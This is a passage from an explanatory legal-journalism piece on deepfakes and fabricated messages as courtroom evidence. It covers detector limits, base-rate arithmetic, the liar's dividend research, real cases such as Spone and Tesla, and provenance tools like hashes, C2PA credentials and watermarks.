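None of this helps much with fake screenshots of text messages, which are the fakes an angry former partner is most likely to make. A real screenshot consists of letters and coloured bubbles drawn by software, and a fake can contain exactly the same ones. It has no skin, breathing or camera noise that a forger could get wrong.

A screenshot of fabricated messages may be a genuine image. Suppose Karen saves a second phone's number under Paul's name, sends herself threats from that phone and takes a screenshot of them. A perfect image detector would correctly classify the screenshot as unaltered.

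Software that looks for AI-written text is not much use either. It typically checks whether the words are unusually predictable, and "I know where you park" is too short to show a pattern. Karen could also have typed the message herself, without AI. Chandra and colleagues removed images without realistic faces from their collection, so their results don't cover plain screenshots. Even on pictures with faces, the retrained detectors were 9 percent less accurate when there was text on top.

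### What an alarm means

The chance that a flagged file is really fake depends on how many of the files tested are fake, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine files. Police run it on 1,000 files, of which 20 are fake. It flags 19 of the fakes and 49 of the 980 genuine files. Only 19 of the 68 flagged files, or about 28 percent, are fake.

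If p is the share of files that are fake, s the share of fakes the detector flags and f the share of genuine files it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

| Fakes per 1,000 files | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Alarms that are right | "Genuine" results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
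| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 285 | 35 | 89% | 2.2% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 5% |

For Paul, the relevant share is roughly the share of fakes among threatening voicemails that one parent presents during a custody fight, that the other denies on oath, and that don't appear on his phone bill. Nobody knows that number, but it is surely much higher than the share of fakes among all voicemails, which must be tiny. An alarm about Karen's voicemail would therefore be stronger evidence of a fake than an alarm about a file that police had picked at random.

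When fakes are rare, almost all of a detector's "genuine" results are correct, but a wrong one can still harm an innocent person. In the first row of the table, 931 of the 932 files that the detector clears are genuine, and a prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury so. The remaining file is one of the 20 fakes. If those fakes accuse 20 innocent people, one of them will have asked for a test and received another piece of evidence against them. The detector in the table misses 5 percent of fakes however common they are, and real detectors may miss many more. The best commercial audio detector in the 2024 test missed 16 percent.

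Running several detectors helps less than it seems to, because they are often trained on the same public collections and tend to make mistakes on the same files. If two detectors like the one in the example made completely independent mistakes, a second flag on a file from the first batch would raise the chance that it was fake from 28 to 88 percent. Shared mistakes make that increase smaller. *The Baltimore Banner*'s experts were therefore sensible to remain cautious about the Eiswert clip even though all of their programs flagged it as fake.

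### What a forensic examiner adds

A human examiner can look beyond the file. If Karen had kept her phone, an examiner could have checked whether the voicemail was in the phone's voicemail storage, with a caller's number and arrival time, or only in a downloads folder. Phones also tend to number text messages in the order they store them, so a message that someone inserted later may be out of sequence. Deleted files can also survive, as Brooke Schinault's picture of an invented intruder did.

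Examiners also look for physical contradictions. Shadows from one lamp should all be consistent with a single lamp position, and a mirror should show what is in front of it. Each camera sensor has small flaws that leave a faint pattern in its pictures, so an examiner who has the camera can sometimes test whether it took a particular photograph. In a sound recording, a sudden change in the background hum may reveal a cut. An examiner can show findings like these to jurors, who can judge them for themselves, which they can't do with a score from detection software.

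It is less clear how often examiners are right. Three experienced labellers and four research interns labelled the files for Deepfake-Eval-2024. When the team's leader rechecked a sample, the labels differed for between 6.6 and 9 percent of items. Chandra and colleagues concluded that people doing this work are at least 90 percent accurate. But the recheck measured agreement, and two people with the same training can agree on a wrong answer. The team also relied mainly on public sources, such as earlier copies of a picture or reports by fact-checkers, which usually won't exist for a private voicemail.

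They also could not distinguish some AI speech from that of a very skilled human impressionist. The difference would matter to Paul only under the draft deepfake rule, which is limited to generative AI.

An examiner who receives only a compressed copy cannot use most of these methods and may report an inconclusive result. A juror could easily take that to mean the expert found nothing wrong.

### The New Hampshire acquittal

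In September 2026 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Jaxen Cole, a motorcycle stunt rider with a large online following, in the state's first prosecution under its deepfake law. Local reporting gives little support for the view in Sandle (2026), *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, that the verdict is a sign of how hard it is to prove that something is AI-generated.

The case concerned body camera video of Cole talking to Officer John Skehan at the Laconia police station in February 2025. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, prosecutors said Cole posted a version in which someone had digitally changed the officer's words. In the posted clip, the officer tells Cole he is "obviously the best" at what he does and says he enjoys Cole's videos. A grand jury indicted Cole on two felony counts, and a trial jury found him not guilty (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not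 guilty on felony deepfake charges*).

Police had the original footage, so prosecutors could compare what the officer said with what he seemed to say in the post. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer told The Laconia Daily Sun that the clip was satire or parody, which the Constitution protects. She didn't argue that it was genuine. The law also required prosecutors to prove that Cole meant to embarrass, harass or similarly harm the officer. A juror could have been certain that the voice was fake and still have voted to acquit because a policeman gushing about motorcycle stunts seemed to be a joke. Juries don't explain acquittals, so some jurors may have had doubts about the technology, but nothing in the coverage suggests that.

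The Laconia case is more useful as a contrast with Paul's. The clip altered a real conversation that a police camera had recorded, so it could be compared with the original. Karen's voicemail would be a recording of something that never happened, so Paul has no original to play to the jury, and no detector or examiner can produce one.

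## How people dismiss true evidence as fake

With no original to play to the jury, Paul can do little except say that the voicemail is fake. A man who really had threatened to burn the house down could say the same thing. Because most people now know that software can copy a voice, he would sound more believable than he would have in 2010, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

### The argument for a liar's dividend

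The term comes from two law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, made an argument that has roughly four steps:

1. Convincing fake recordings become common.
2. The public learns about them, partly from people trying to protect it.
3. People who know that recordings can be fake start to doubt recordings in general, including real ones.
4. Someone caught on a genuine recording can therefore call it a deepfake, and part of the audience will wonder.

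If this is right, the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers". Chesney and Citron thought existing distrust of the news would make it worse. So would people's tendency to accept whatever suits them, because a claim of fakery gives the accused person's supporters an excuse to ignore the recording. They also described a tactic in which the liar produces altered evidence that seems to contradict the accusation. This is riskier than a denial because other people can examine the forged file.

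The third step is the easiest to dispute, because a warning about fakes might make people more careful instead of more cynical. A careful person asks where a recording came from, and a good answer would undermine the liar's claim that it is fake. But the voice clone experiment gives the step some support, since listeners who knew about the clones also doubted many of the real voices.

### Testing the idea on politicians

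In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested Chesney and Citron's prediction in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults from February 2021 to November 2022. Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians said something insensitive or embarrassing. About 11,800 read about the incident, and about 3,500 watched a video.

In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician. Others saw a response, written by the researchers, that called the story or video fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents. The researchers then asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

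When people had read about the incident, the two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average, which political psychologists would call a small to medium effect. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of the people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a claim of fakery. Even people from the opposing party became slightly less opposed to the politician.

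With video, by contrast, three of the four comparisons found no clear effect. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment repeated the first one almost two years later, when the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. Chesney and Citron would have expected the effect to appear as more people learned about deepfakes. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been keener to defend their own side, and it recruited participants through a different survey company. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

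In one experiment, calling a story fake won more support than apologising. Less often mentioned is that it did not do significantly better than simply denying the story. If calling a story fake works no better than denying it, liars may be gaining only what they have always gained from lying. But Schiff and colleagues point out that simple denials may also have become more effective now that people know about fakes, which their experiment could not test.

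*Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, mentions another experiment in which fact-checking could eliminate the dividend. That is encouraging for trials, where the other side can always reply.

### From voters to jurors

The results on belief matter more to a court than those on support, because jurors have to decide whether something happened. Support doesn't measure that, since a voter can believe that a politician said something awful and still vote for him. The results on belief are also less consistent. Most of the experiments found no clear change, but in the last one, which used a more precise question about the text reports, 44 percent of people who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a claim of fakery.

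If jurors reacted in the same way, the claim would change the mind of about one member of a twelve-person jury, on average. One holdout can prevent a conviction, because American criminal verdicts must be unanimous. But this estimate is very rough, because the participants saw one unanswered statement on a screen, while jurors hear witnesses, watch the other side reply and argue with each other for hours.

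The difference between text and video may not carry over to courts either. The text was a transcript with no obvious source, unlike a screenshot from a witness's own phone. The participants who trusted the videos did so in 2021 and 2022, when few of them would have seen a convincing fake. A juror in late 2026 has probably seen hundreds, so it would be unwise to rely on the finding that people don't believe politicians who call a video fake.

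### Deepfake claims in court

Tesla made one of the best-known attempts. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla, which was using the company's Autopilot system, hit a highway barrier in California. His family sued, and their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, about recorded statements he had made on Autopilot's safety, including one from an on-stage interview at a 2016 conference. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine. They said that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many famous people, he was a frequent subject of deepfakes.

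Tesla's lawyers did not say that this recording was a deepfake or offer evidence that anyone had altered it. It was an odd recording to doubt, since an audience had watched the interview. In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called their argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours. The case settled in 2024.

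Two men charged over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 tried something similar. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, the first January 6 defendant to face a jury, raised the possibility that images of him were deepfakes. But Reffitt's son testified against him, as did a man who had travelled to Washington with him, and some of the footage came from a camera on Reffitt's own helmet. The jury convicted him in 2022. Lawyers for Joshua Doolin also suggested that AI might have created or altered video evidence, and the court convicted him in 2023. (President Trump later pardoned both men along with most other January 6 defendants.)

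Canada's few criminal cases about deepfakes have mostly involved people dismissing true evidence as fake, according to Emily Hazlett, a class-action defence lawyer interviewed in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026). Canadian law presumes that electronic evidence is authentic if the system that stored it was working properly. Another lawyer, Kelly Friedman, complained to Mach that many deepfakes could easily meet that test. A Canadian defendant who calls a recording fake may therefore have to argue mainly about how much weight the court should give it.

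These defences relied on the claim that somebody could have forged the evidence. None identified a likely forger or explained how the forger got the file to the police. Max Amyda's lawyer also relied on the general possibility of deepfakes and lost. The courts handled such claims without much difficulty.

However, the claims of fakery that reach a judgment are probably the weakest ones. If a prosecutor drops a charge because she can't disprove such a claim, the court makes no ruling and nobody finds out whether the claim was true. A bare claim of fakery also sounds the same whether it is true or false. Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal, said from the start that the clip of his voice was fake, and his employer still sent him home.

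### The cheerleading videos

Falsely claiming that a recording is fake can also incriminate the person who passed it on, because they are the obvious suspect for making it. This happened to Raffaela Spone, a Pennsylvania woman whose daughter belonged to a competitive cheerleading gym.

In July 2020 Spone began sending anonymous texts about three other girls at the gym, first to the coaches and then to the girls' mothers. She attached photos and videos in which the girls were drinking, vaping or apparently naked, and called herself a concerned parent. One of the mothers went to the police. According to Chung (2025), in *Raffaella Spone v. Matthew Reiss*, a federal appeals decision, she told an officer that the images were deepfakes, that all three girls were minors and that her daughter had received messages telling her to kill herself. (Chung took these facts from Spone's own lawsuit, which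 the court had to assume was accurate.)

Police traced the texts to Pinger, an app that gives people phone numbers separate from their usual account. Pinger's records led to an internet connection at Spone's home, and her phone contained the messages. This was strong evidence that she had sent them, but it did not show where the images came from. Police relied on an "eye test" to decide whether the images were fake, according to Courthouse News' *Cheerleader's mom urges Third Circuit to make police pay for faulty case* (2025). Her lawyer argued that they should have seized and examined the device that supposedly contained the deepfake.

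In March 2021 prosecutors charged Spone with three counts of cyber harassment of a child and three of harassment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021) reported their theory that she wanted to force the girls off the team. The district attorney, Matthew Weintraub, told a press conference that the images were deepfakes, and the story spread worldwide. Spone received death threats, according to Kleeman's *Believe it or not* (2024).

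Specialists doubted that the video was fake. Henry Ajder, who studies deepfakes, thought it "very, very unlikely" that someone like Spone could have made a convincing fake of the girls vaping, according to Futurism. Chris Umé, who had made a famous series of Tom Cruise deepfakes, was sure that the video was real and that the girl was just denying it. Ajder's argument was a good one in 2021, when making such a video took skill, but it would not help a person in Spone's position now, because almost anyone could make one.

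A hearing that May undermined the deepfake claim. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment* (2021) quoted Weintraub's admission that police were "unable to confirm the video evidence was falsified". One mother recognised the pictures as ones her daughter had posted online. Some doubt remains about the other images. A notice about the same hearing, CrimeWatch's *Chalfont woman ordered to face trial for cyber harassing three teens* (2021), still described one photograph as manipulated to make a girl look unclothed. No court ever decided whether that photograph had been manipulated.

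The trial began in March 2022. Prosecutors dropped the cyber harassment charges and told jurors that they were not alleging a deepfake and that it "doesn't matter", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks cheerleading mom goes on trial for allegedly harassing her daughter’s rivals* (2022). Spone had refused two deals from prosecutors, one of which would have erased her record after six months. The jury convicted her of three counts of harassment, and the judge gave her three years of probation.

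In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Raffaela Marie Spone* (Panella, 2023), an appeals court upheld Spone's convictions. She did not argue on appeal that someone else had sent the texts. The offence covers repeated anonymous messages meant to harass, annoy or alarm, so the convictions did not depend on whether the pictures were real. Spone argued that she had not had an impartial jury because of the publicity, but the court held that she had raised this too late.

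Spone was guilty of harassment, but no one has shown that she faked the video. That accusation, which made her notorious, seems to have rested on a mother's word and an officer's impression of the video. The mother may have been sincere, if her daughter had told her it was fake.

Spone sued the officers and Weintraub in January 2023. Gizmodo reported that sworn statements from a cheerleader and a parent appeared to support her claim that officials knew the vaping video was real. In March 2025 the appeals court agreed that her complaint was inadequate because it did not set out facts showing that any officer knew he was swearing to something false. But it held that her harassment conviction did not block a claim about the dropped charges, so she could ask to file a better complaint. At the hearing, one judge had wanted to see evidence "truly manufactured by the prosecution team", rather than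 a witness's story that police wrongly believed. A person falsely accused of making a deepfake may therefore have little recourse against police who honestly believed the accusation.

The same thing could happen to someone who brings police a real threat. Suppose Karen's voicemail was genuine, but police believed Paul when he called it a clone. Karen could then face charges for fabricating evidence and making a false report, and Paul's lawyer could use those charges against her in the custody case.

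### What a claim of fakery is worth

False claims that a recording is fake make true claims less informative, which hurts people who really have been framed. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each face an incriminating recording. Fifty of the recordings are fake, and everyone whose recording is genuine is guilty. All 50 framed people say that the recording against them is fake.

If 10 percent of the 950 guilty people also claim that the evidence is fake, they add 95 false claims to the 50 true ones, and about 34 percent of all the claims are true. If 80 percent of the guilty people do so, they add 760 false claims, and only about 6 percent of all the claims are true.

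| Guilty people who claim fakery | Total claims | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 810 | 6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 5% |

A claim of fakery works like a deepfake detector that catches every fake, with guilty people's claims as its false alarms. When only 10 percent of guilty people claim fakery, a claim is quite useful evidence that a recording is fake. When 80 percent do, a claim barely raises the probability above 5 percent, the share of recordings that were fake to begin with. A framed person makes the same claim in both situations and can't control how many guilty people make it.

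A checkable fact can restore much of the claim's lost credibility. Suppose that 80 percent of guilty people claim fakery, and that phone records contradict the recording for half of the framed people but for only 2 percent of the guilty people who call theirs fake. About 40 people then have helpful records, and roughly 62 percent of them (25 people) were framed. The other 25 framed people have no such records, but neither do about 745 liars, so only 3 percent of the people in that group are telling the truth. Asking for supporting evidence therefore helps people who have it, but makes the rest seem more likely to be guilty than before they claimed fakery.

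Nobody knows how often guilty people claim that real evidence is fake. That presumably depends on what they stand to lose by making the claim, which courts can influence.

### Controlling claims that anything could be fake

The first step of the draft federal deepfake rule would require evidence of fabrication before a judge looked into a particular recording. It would not directly stop a lawyer from telling jurors that they can't trust anything on a screen. In the draft note accompanying the rule, Furman's committee cites two cases to argue that courts can already deal with that tactic.

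In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. The trial judge refused to allow it, and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that decision under Rule 403. The demonstration would have cast doubt on screenshots in general "without any effort to identify a connection to Peterson's case".

That reasoning is sound, but a judge could easily apply it too broadly. Suppose Karen had produced a screenshot of a threat instead of a voicemail, and Paul's lawyer wanted to make an identical one in front of the jury. Some jurors will assume that only an expert could forge one, and they can't properly assess Paul's defence until they know it takes two minutes. If Paul has testified that he never sent the message, the demonstration is relevant to his case. A judge who treated *Peterson* as a ban on demonstrations would exclude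 something the jury needs.

The Constitution may give Paul some protection. In *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a state could not exclude a defendant's evidence that someone else was guilty merely because the prosecution's forensic evidence was strong. But the Court also accepted that judges may exclude evidence with only a speculative link to the case, and a judge might well exclude Paul's demonstration for that reason if Paul had not testified.

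The other case, *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), concerns what lawyers say. Defence counsel in a civil trial told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The federal trial court set aside the judgment for the defendant, applying a rule that forbids remarks so inflammatory or so unsupported that they affect the integrity of the trial. The rule could also protect an innocent criminal defendant if a prosecutor baselessly called his alibi video a deepfake.

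If a defence lawyer wins a guilty defendant's acquittal by making an unsupported claim of fakery, prosecutors can't appeal and no court can order a new trial. The judge therefore has to stop the argument while the lawyer is making it, with little time to decide whether it is unsupported.

Professional rules also limit what lawyers can tell a court. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow closely, forbid lawyers from offering evidence they know is false or referring at trial to anything that admissible evidence will not support. But a criminal defence lawyer may still make prosecutors prove every element of their case. If a client has privately admitted sending a threat, the lawyer can't tell jurors that it is a deepfake. The lawyer can still argue that prosecutors have not proved who sent it, though jurors may not notice much difference between the two claims.

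This distinction can hurt an innocent client. If Paul testifies that he never left the voicemail, his lawyer has evidence for calling it a fake. If he stays silent, the lawyer may have only Karen's motive and her missing phone. A strict judge might then let the lawyer argue that prosecutors haven't proved their case but forbid the word "deepfake". Paul would have to choose between giving up his right to silence and leaving the jury to work out his defence for itself.

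A judge could also give the jury a fair instruction, telling them not to reject a recording merely because fakes exist or accept it merely because it looks or sounds real. Jurors should consider the evidence about that particular recording, including who produced it and what is missing. Judges probably shouldn't give this instruction in every trial, because it would raise the subject of deepfakes with jurors who had no reason to think about them. It makes more sense when a party has disputed a recording.

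Judges often tell juries not to speculate. In a deepfake case, jurors might take this to mean that they need proof of forgery before they can doubt a recording, even though the defendant doesn't have to prove anything. The judge should tell them that they may have a reasonable doubt about a recording even if nobody has shown how it was faked.

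## Proving where a file or message came from

Jurors deciding whether a recording or message is genuine need evidence of its provenance, meaning where it came from and what people have done to it since. This evidence doesn't depend on how convincing a fake looks or sounds. For example, a forged text message can be perfectly worded but missing from the phone that supposedly received it.

### Hashes and chain of custody

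A hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, which certificates use to confirm an exact copy. With the common SHA-256 method, the code has 64 characters, and changing a single pixel of a picture produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. An examiner who copies a phone can hash the copy immediately and again before trial. If the codes match, nobody altered the copy in between, though the original file may still have been fake.

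A different hash doesn't prove tampering either. Messaging apps often compress photographs, so the picture that arrives has a different hash from the original, even if the two look identical.

A chain of custody is the record of who held an item and when. Lawyers check it for gaps and for people who could have changed the item. A complete record is good evidence that nobody swapped a phone in the police storeroom. But the record usually begins when police receive the item, after a forger would have finished, so it doesn't show that the contents are genuine.

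### Copying messages from the original phone

A phone keeps its messages in a database. Each entry normally includes the message's text, the time, the other party's number or account, and whether the phone sent or received it. Forensic software can copy this database from an unlocked phone. A basic copy contains roughly what a backup would, while a fuller one can include system logs and remnants of deleted messages.

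Police sometimes photograph the screen instead, which is a much weaker check because the screen shows the name the phone's owner gave a contact, not the number behind it. A copy of the database would include the number, so it would immediately expose Karen if she had saved a second phone's number as "Paul".

A matching entry in the phone's message database proves that the phone stored the message, apparently from that number or account, but not who typed it. A skilled forger might alter the database, though ordinary users can't normally access it, and other logs could contradict the change.

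### Checking one text message

Suppose Karen's evidence is a screenshot of a threatening text from "Paul", timestamped 11:40 on a Saturday night, and she still has her phone. An investigator could look in five places.

| Where to look | What supports the screenshot | What counts against it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karen's phone | The same message, from Paul's number | No message, or one from another number saved as "Paul" | Karen deleted the thread, or someone spoofed Paul's number |
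| Paul's phone | A matching sent message | No message and no sign of a deletion | Paul deleted it, or someone else used his phone |
| Backups and linked devices | A copy in either person's backup | A backup of Karen's phone from Sunday morning without the message | Deleting a message on one device removed it from the others |
| Phone company's log | A text from Paul's number to Karen's at 11:40 | No text between the two numbers that night | The message went over the internet, or the log has expired |
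| Messaging company's records | Paul's account was active, from his usual connection | Someone opened the account from Karen's home | The company keeps few records, or the sender hid the connection |

Karen's phone is the best place to start, because someone who receives a threat and reports it has a good reason to keep it. Her phone might still lack a real message if she found it upsetting and deleted the thread. An empty thread on Paul's phone proves less, since a man who sent a threat would want to delete it. iPhones normally keep deleted messages in a recovery folder for about a month, and gaps in the message database's numbering can suggest a deletion. But to show that he didn't delete a message, Paul may have to let an examiner see much of his phone.

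Forensic software often displays message times in Coordinated Universal Time, so a text sent from Baltimore at 11:40 on a Saturday night in summer can appear as 3:40 on Sunday morning. An officer who missed this might think that Karen had invented the time, or that Paul's alibi for Saturday didn't matter. People can also change the clock on their own phone, but not on a phone company's computers.

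Phone companies log the numbers and times of ordinary texts, but they generally keep the words only briefly or not at all. Messages sent through iMessage, WhatsApp and similar services travel as internet data and don't appear in the log as texts. So a phone bill with no text to Karen is strong evidence that Paul's number didn't send her an ordinary text, but almost no evidence against a WhatsApp message. A cropped screenshot may not show which kind of message it was, and the same question is open about Melissa Sims's phone records.

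A company that runs an encrypted messaging service usually can't read the messages, but it may still know when someone opened an account and which internet connections they used. Signal, a messaging app designed for privacy, keeps little more than the date a person joined and the date they last connected. Apple can often read messages backed up to its servers, unless the user has turned on Apple's strongest encryption.

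Comparing the sender's and recipient's records is better than checking only one. If Karen's phone shows a text from Paul's number but his phone company has no record of sending it, someone probably spoofed the number. If the text came from a fake account, investigators need records from the company that provided the account. Police used such records to trace Raffaela Spone's anonymous texts to her home.

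An AI company's records could also expose a forger. A voice cloning service might have a copy of a faked threat, along with the time it was made and the name on the account. But an accused person would have to work out which of many services to ask, and a forger who ran the software on a home computer would leave no such record.

### Why prosecutors can get more than the defence

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, stops certain phone and internet companies from giving the contents of messages to private parties, or to the government without a warrant, with narrow exceptions. Prosecutors can apply for a warrant, but defendants can't, and their lawyers count as private parties under the Act.

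The government can also require a company to preserve records for 90 days, and can extend that period, while it seeks a warrant or court order. A defence lawyer can ask a company to do the same, but the Act doesn't require the company to agree. A suspect may not have a lawyer until after the records have expired.

The exceptions help some defendants. One lets a company disclose a message if the sender or recipient consents. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that this exception also covers posts that a user has made public, according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*. But consent works badly for someone a forger has impersonated. If the threats came from an account in Paul's name that he never opened, he would have to present himself as its owner to consent, which would contradict his defence that the account isn't his.

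California courts have since argued about whether the Act protects social media messages. Adrian Pina, who is accused of murdering his brother, wanted two years of his brother's posts and messages because he believed they might show that his brother had a violent character. According to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Snap refused his lawyer's subpoena and Meta ignored it. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal decided that the Act did not protect the companies, because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes.

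The case went on to the California Supreme Court. EFF, the Wikimedia Foundation and other groups urged the justices to reverse the ruling, according to Yamada in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications*. ACLU of Northern California's *Request for Depublication* (2024) acknowledged that the case affects both users' privacy and defendants' ability to get the information they need. The appeal court's reading would help Paul if Karen had told a friend on Instagram that she was faking a threat. It could also help an abusive husband trying to use a lawsuit to read his wife's messages. Courts elsewhere have generally been less generous to defendants. The District of Columbia's highest court held in *Facebook v. Wint* (2019) that a defendant's subpoena can't make a company disclose private messages.

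But the Act allows companies to give private parties records that don't include the contents of messages, so Paul's lawyer can subpoena a log of texts between two numbers, or the email address and internet connections linked to an account. These are often the most useful records for someone accused on the basis of a fake screenshot. Paul can also get his own phone bill and download data from his own accounts without a subpoena.

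### How cameras and editing programs sign files

A forger who changes a file can compute a new hash for it. A digital signature is harder to replace, because making one requires a secret key. Most signed photographs use the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera records facts such as the device and the time, adds a hash of the picture, and signs all of this with its secret key. The resulting content credentials accompany the file. An editing program that supports the standard can add a signed record of what the user changed.

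To verify the credentials, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the matching public key, and checks whether a trusted authority certified that key. If everything matches, nobody has altered the signed content since the holder of the key signed it. The recorded facts are still only as trustworthy as the person, organization or device that signed them.

Apple uses a separate design called Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how the camera's sensor signs the raw picture before any software can change it. The sensor creates its secret key in the factory and never releases it. The signed data includes the earliest time someone could have taken the photograph, and a second timestamp soon afterwards sets the latest. If the user wants a viewable copy, Apple's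 servers check the signatures, process the picture as little as possible and sign the result. The user can then edit the normal photograph while the reference copy still shows what the sensor recorded.

This could be excellent evidence for an alibi. If Paul had taken such a photograph of the band at 11:40, prosecutors could hardly argue that AI had made it, though they could still argue that a friend was holding his phone. But the feature is optional (Apple, 2026), and few people would think to use it at a concert because they don't expect to need an alibi.

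### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can't show that the scene in front of the camera was real. People can stage an event or photograph a screen. This is a serious weakness for messages, because someone could display a fake thread on one phone and photograph it with another. The photo's credentials would be valid and would correctly record that a camera took it.

Some manufacturers try to detect photographs of screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a 3D check that can tell a real subject from a flat image on a screen, but this would be little help with messages, since a genuine text is also a flat image on a screen. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers raised the same objection to Apple's feature. Gregory notes that Apple analyses the sensor data for signs of fraud, but its technical paper does not specify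 whether this includes checking for photographs of screens.

Signing systems can also fail. On August 27, 2025, Nikon released software that added content credentials to its Z6 III camera. A photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw, and Nikon confirmed a fault on September 4 and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The flaw let someone obtain a fraudulent signature on an image. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revoking them was the right response, but it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. If one of them had relied on a signed picture in court, the other side could have pointed to the revocation.

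Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that people can forge the signed credentials that Android phones attach to photographs. A court should still treat a valid signature as strong evidence, but it should let the opposing party ask about the device and any known flaws in it.

### Watermarks from AI generators

Some AI tools add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the pixels or sound of whatever they produce. If a detector made for that watermark finds a clear match, that is good evidence that the tool made or altered the file. Unlike content credentials, a watermark can often survive a screenshot or compression.

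If a watermark detector finds nothing, the file may still be a fake made with another company's tool or with software that adds no watermark. TikTok's checking website, for instance, covers only content made with tools from its owner, ByteDance, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters.

Watermarks can also cast doubt on genuine pictures. Apple said in September 2026 that it would later add SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, to most edited images, depending on the edit. If an innocent man then used AI to remove a stranger from the background of his alibi photograph, prosecutors might truthfully tell the jury that it contains an AI watermark, even though the watermark wouldn't show that he had changed anything important.

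Text is harder to mark. A common method slightly favours some words over others, but this pattern can be detected only in a fairly long passage, not in a short threat. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by Claude.

### Why a missing credential proves so little

Most genuine photographs have no content credentials. Google's Pixel 10 phones were the first Pixels to add them to every picture taken with the built-in camera app, according to Google's announcement (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). Apple's system is limited to its Pro models and is off by default. Canon launched a service for news organisations, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, that works with two professional cameras (Canon, 2026). Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, who need a licence (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*).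 As of December 2026, Sony's service covers still photographs but not video.

A signed file can lose its credentials when someone shares it. In a test reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the *Washington Post* posted a signed AI video to eight social platforms. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them.

Platforms' AI labels are also unreliable. In one audit, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them correctly. It tested the platforms again in March 2026 with more than 200 items, and its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported inconsistent and often poor results. One reason is that platforms look for different kinds of data. Pinterest, for example, recognised OpenAI's version of the C2PA data but not Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social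 media*. YouTube has since announced automatic labels based on both C2PA data and SynthID, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026), so labelling may improve.

A missing credential is weak evidence today that a photograph is fake, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 1,000 disputed photographs are fake, none of the fakes has a valid credential, and 10 percent of the 950 genuine ones do. Of the 905 photographs without a credential, 855 are genuine, or 94.5 percent, compared with 95 percent of all 1,000.

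Now suppose that 90 percent of the genuine photographs have credentials. Of the 145 photographs without one, 50 are fake and 95, or 66 percent, are genuine. A missing credential is now a reason for suspicion, but many of those 95 genuine photographs would belong to people who have old or cheap phones, or who received the picture through an app that removed the credential. If judges and police came to expect credentials, a poor defendant with a real alibi photograph could look like a forger. They should at least ask whether the person's phone could have signed the picture and whether the credential would have survived being sent.

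### Labelling laws in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, including text, images, audio and video. The duty began on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until December 2. That grace period has expired, and companies that don't comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

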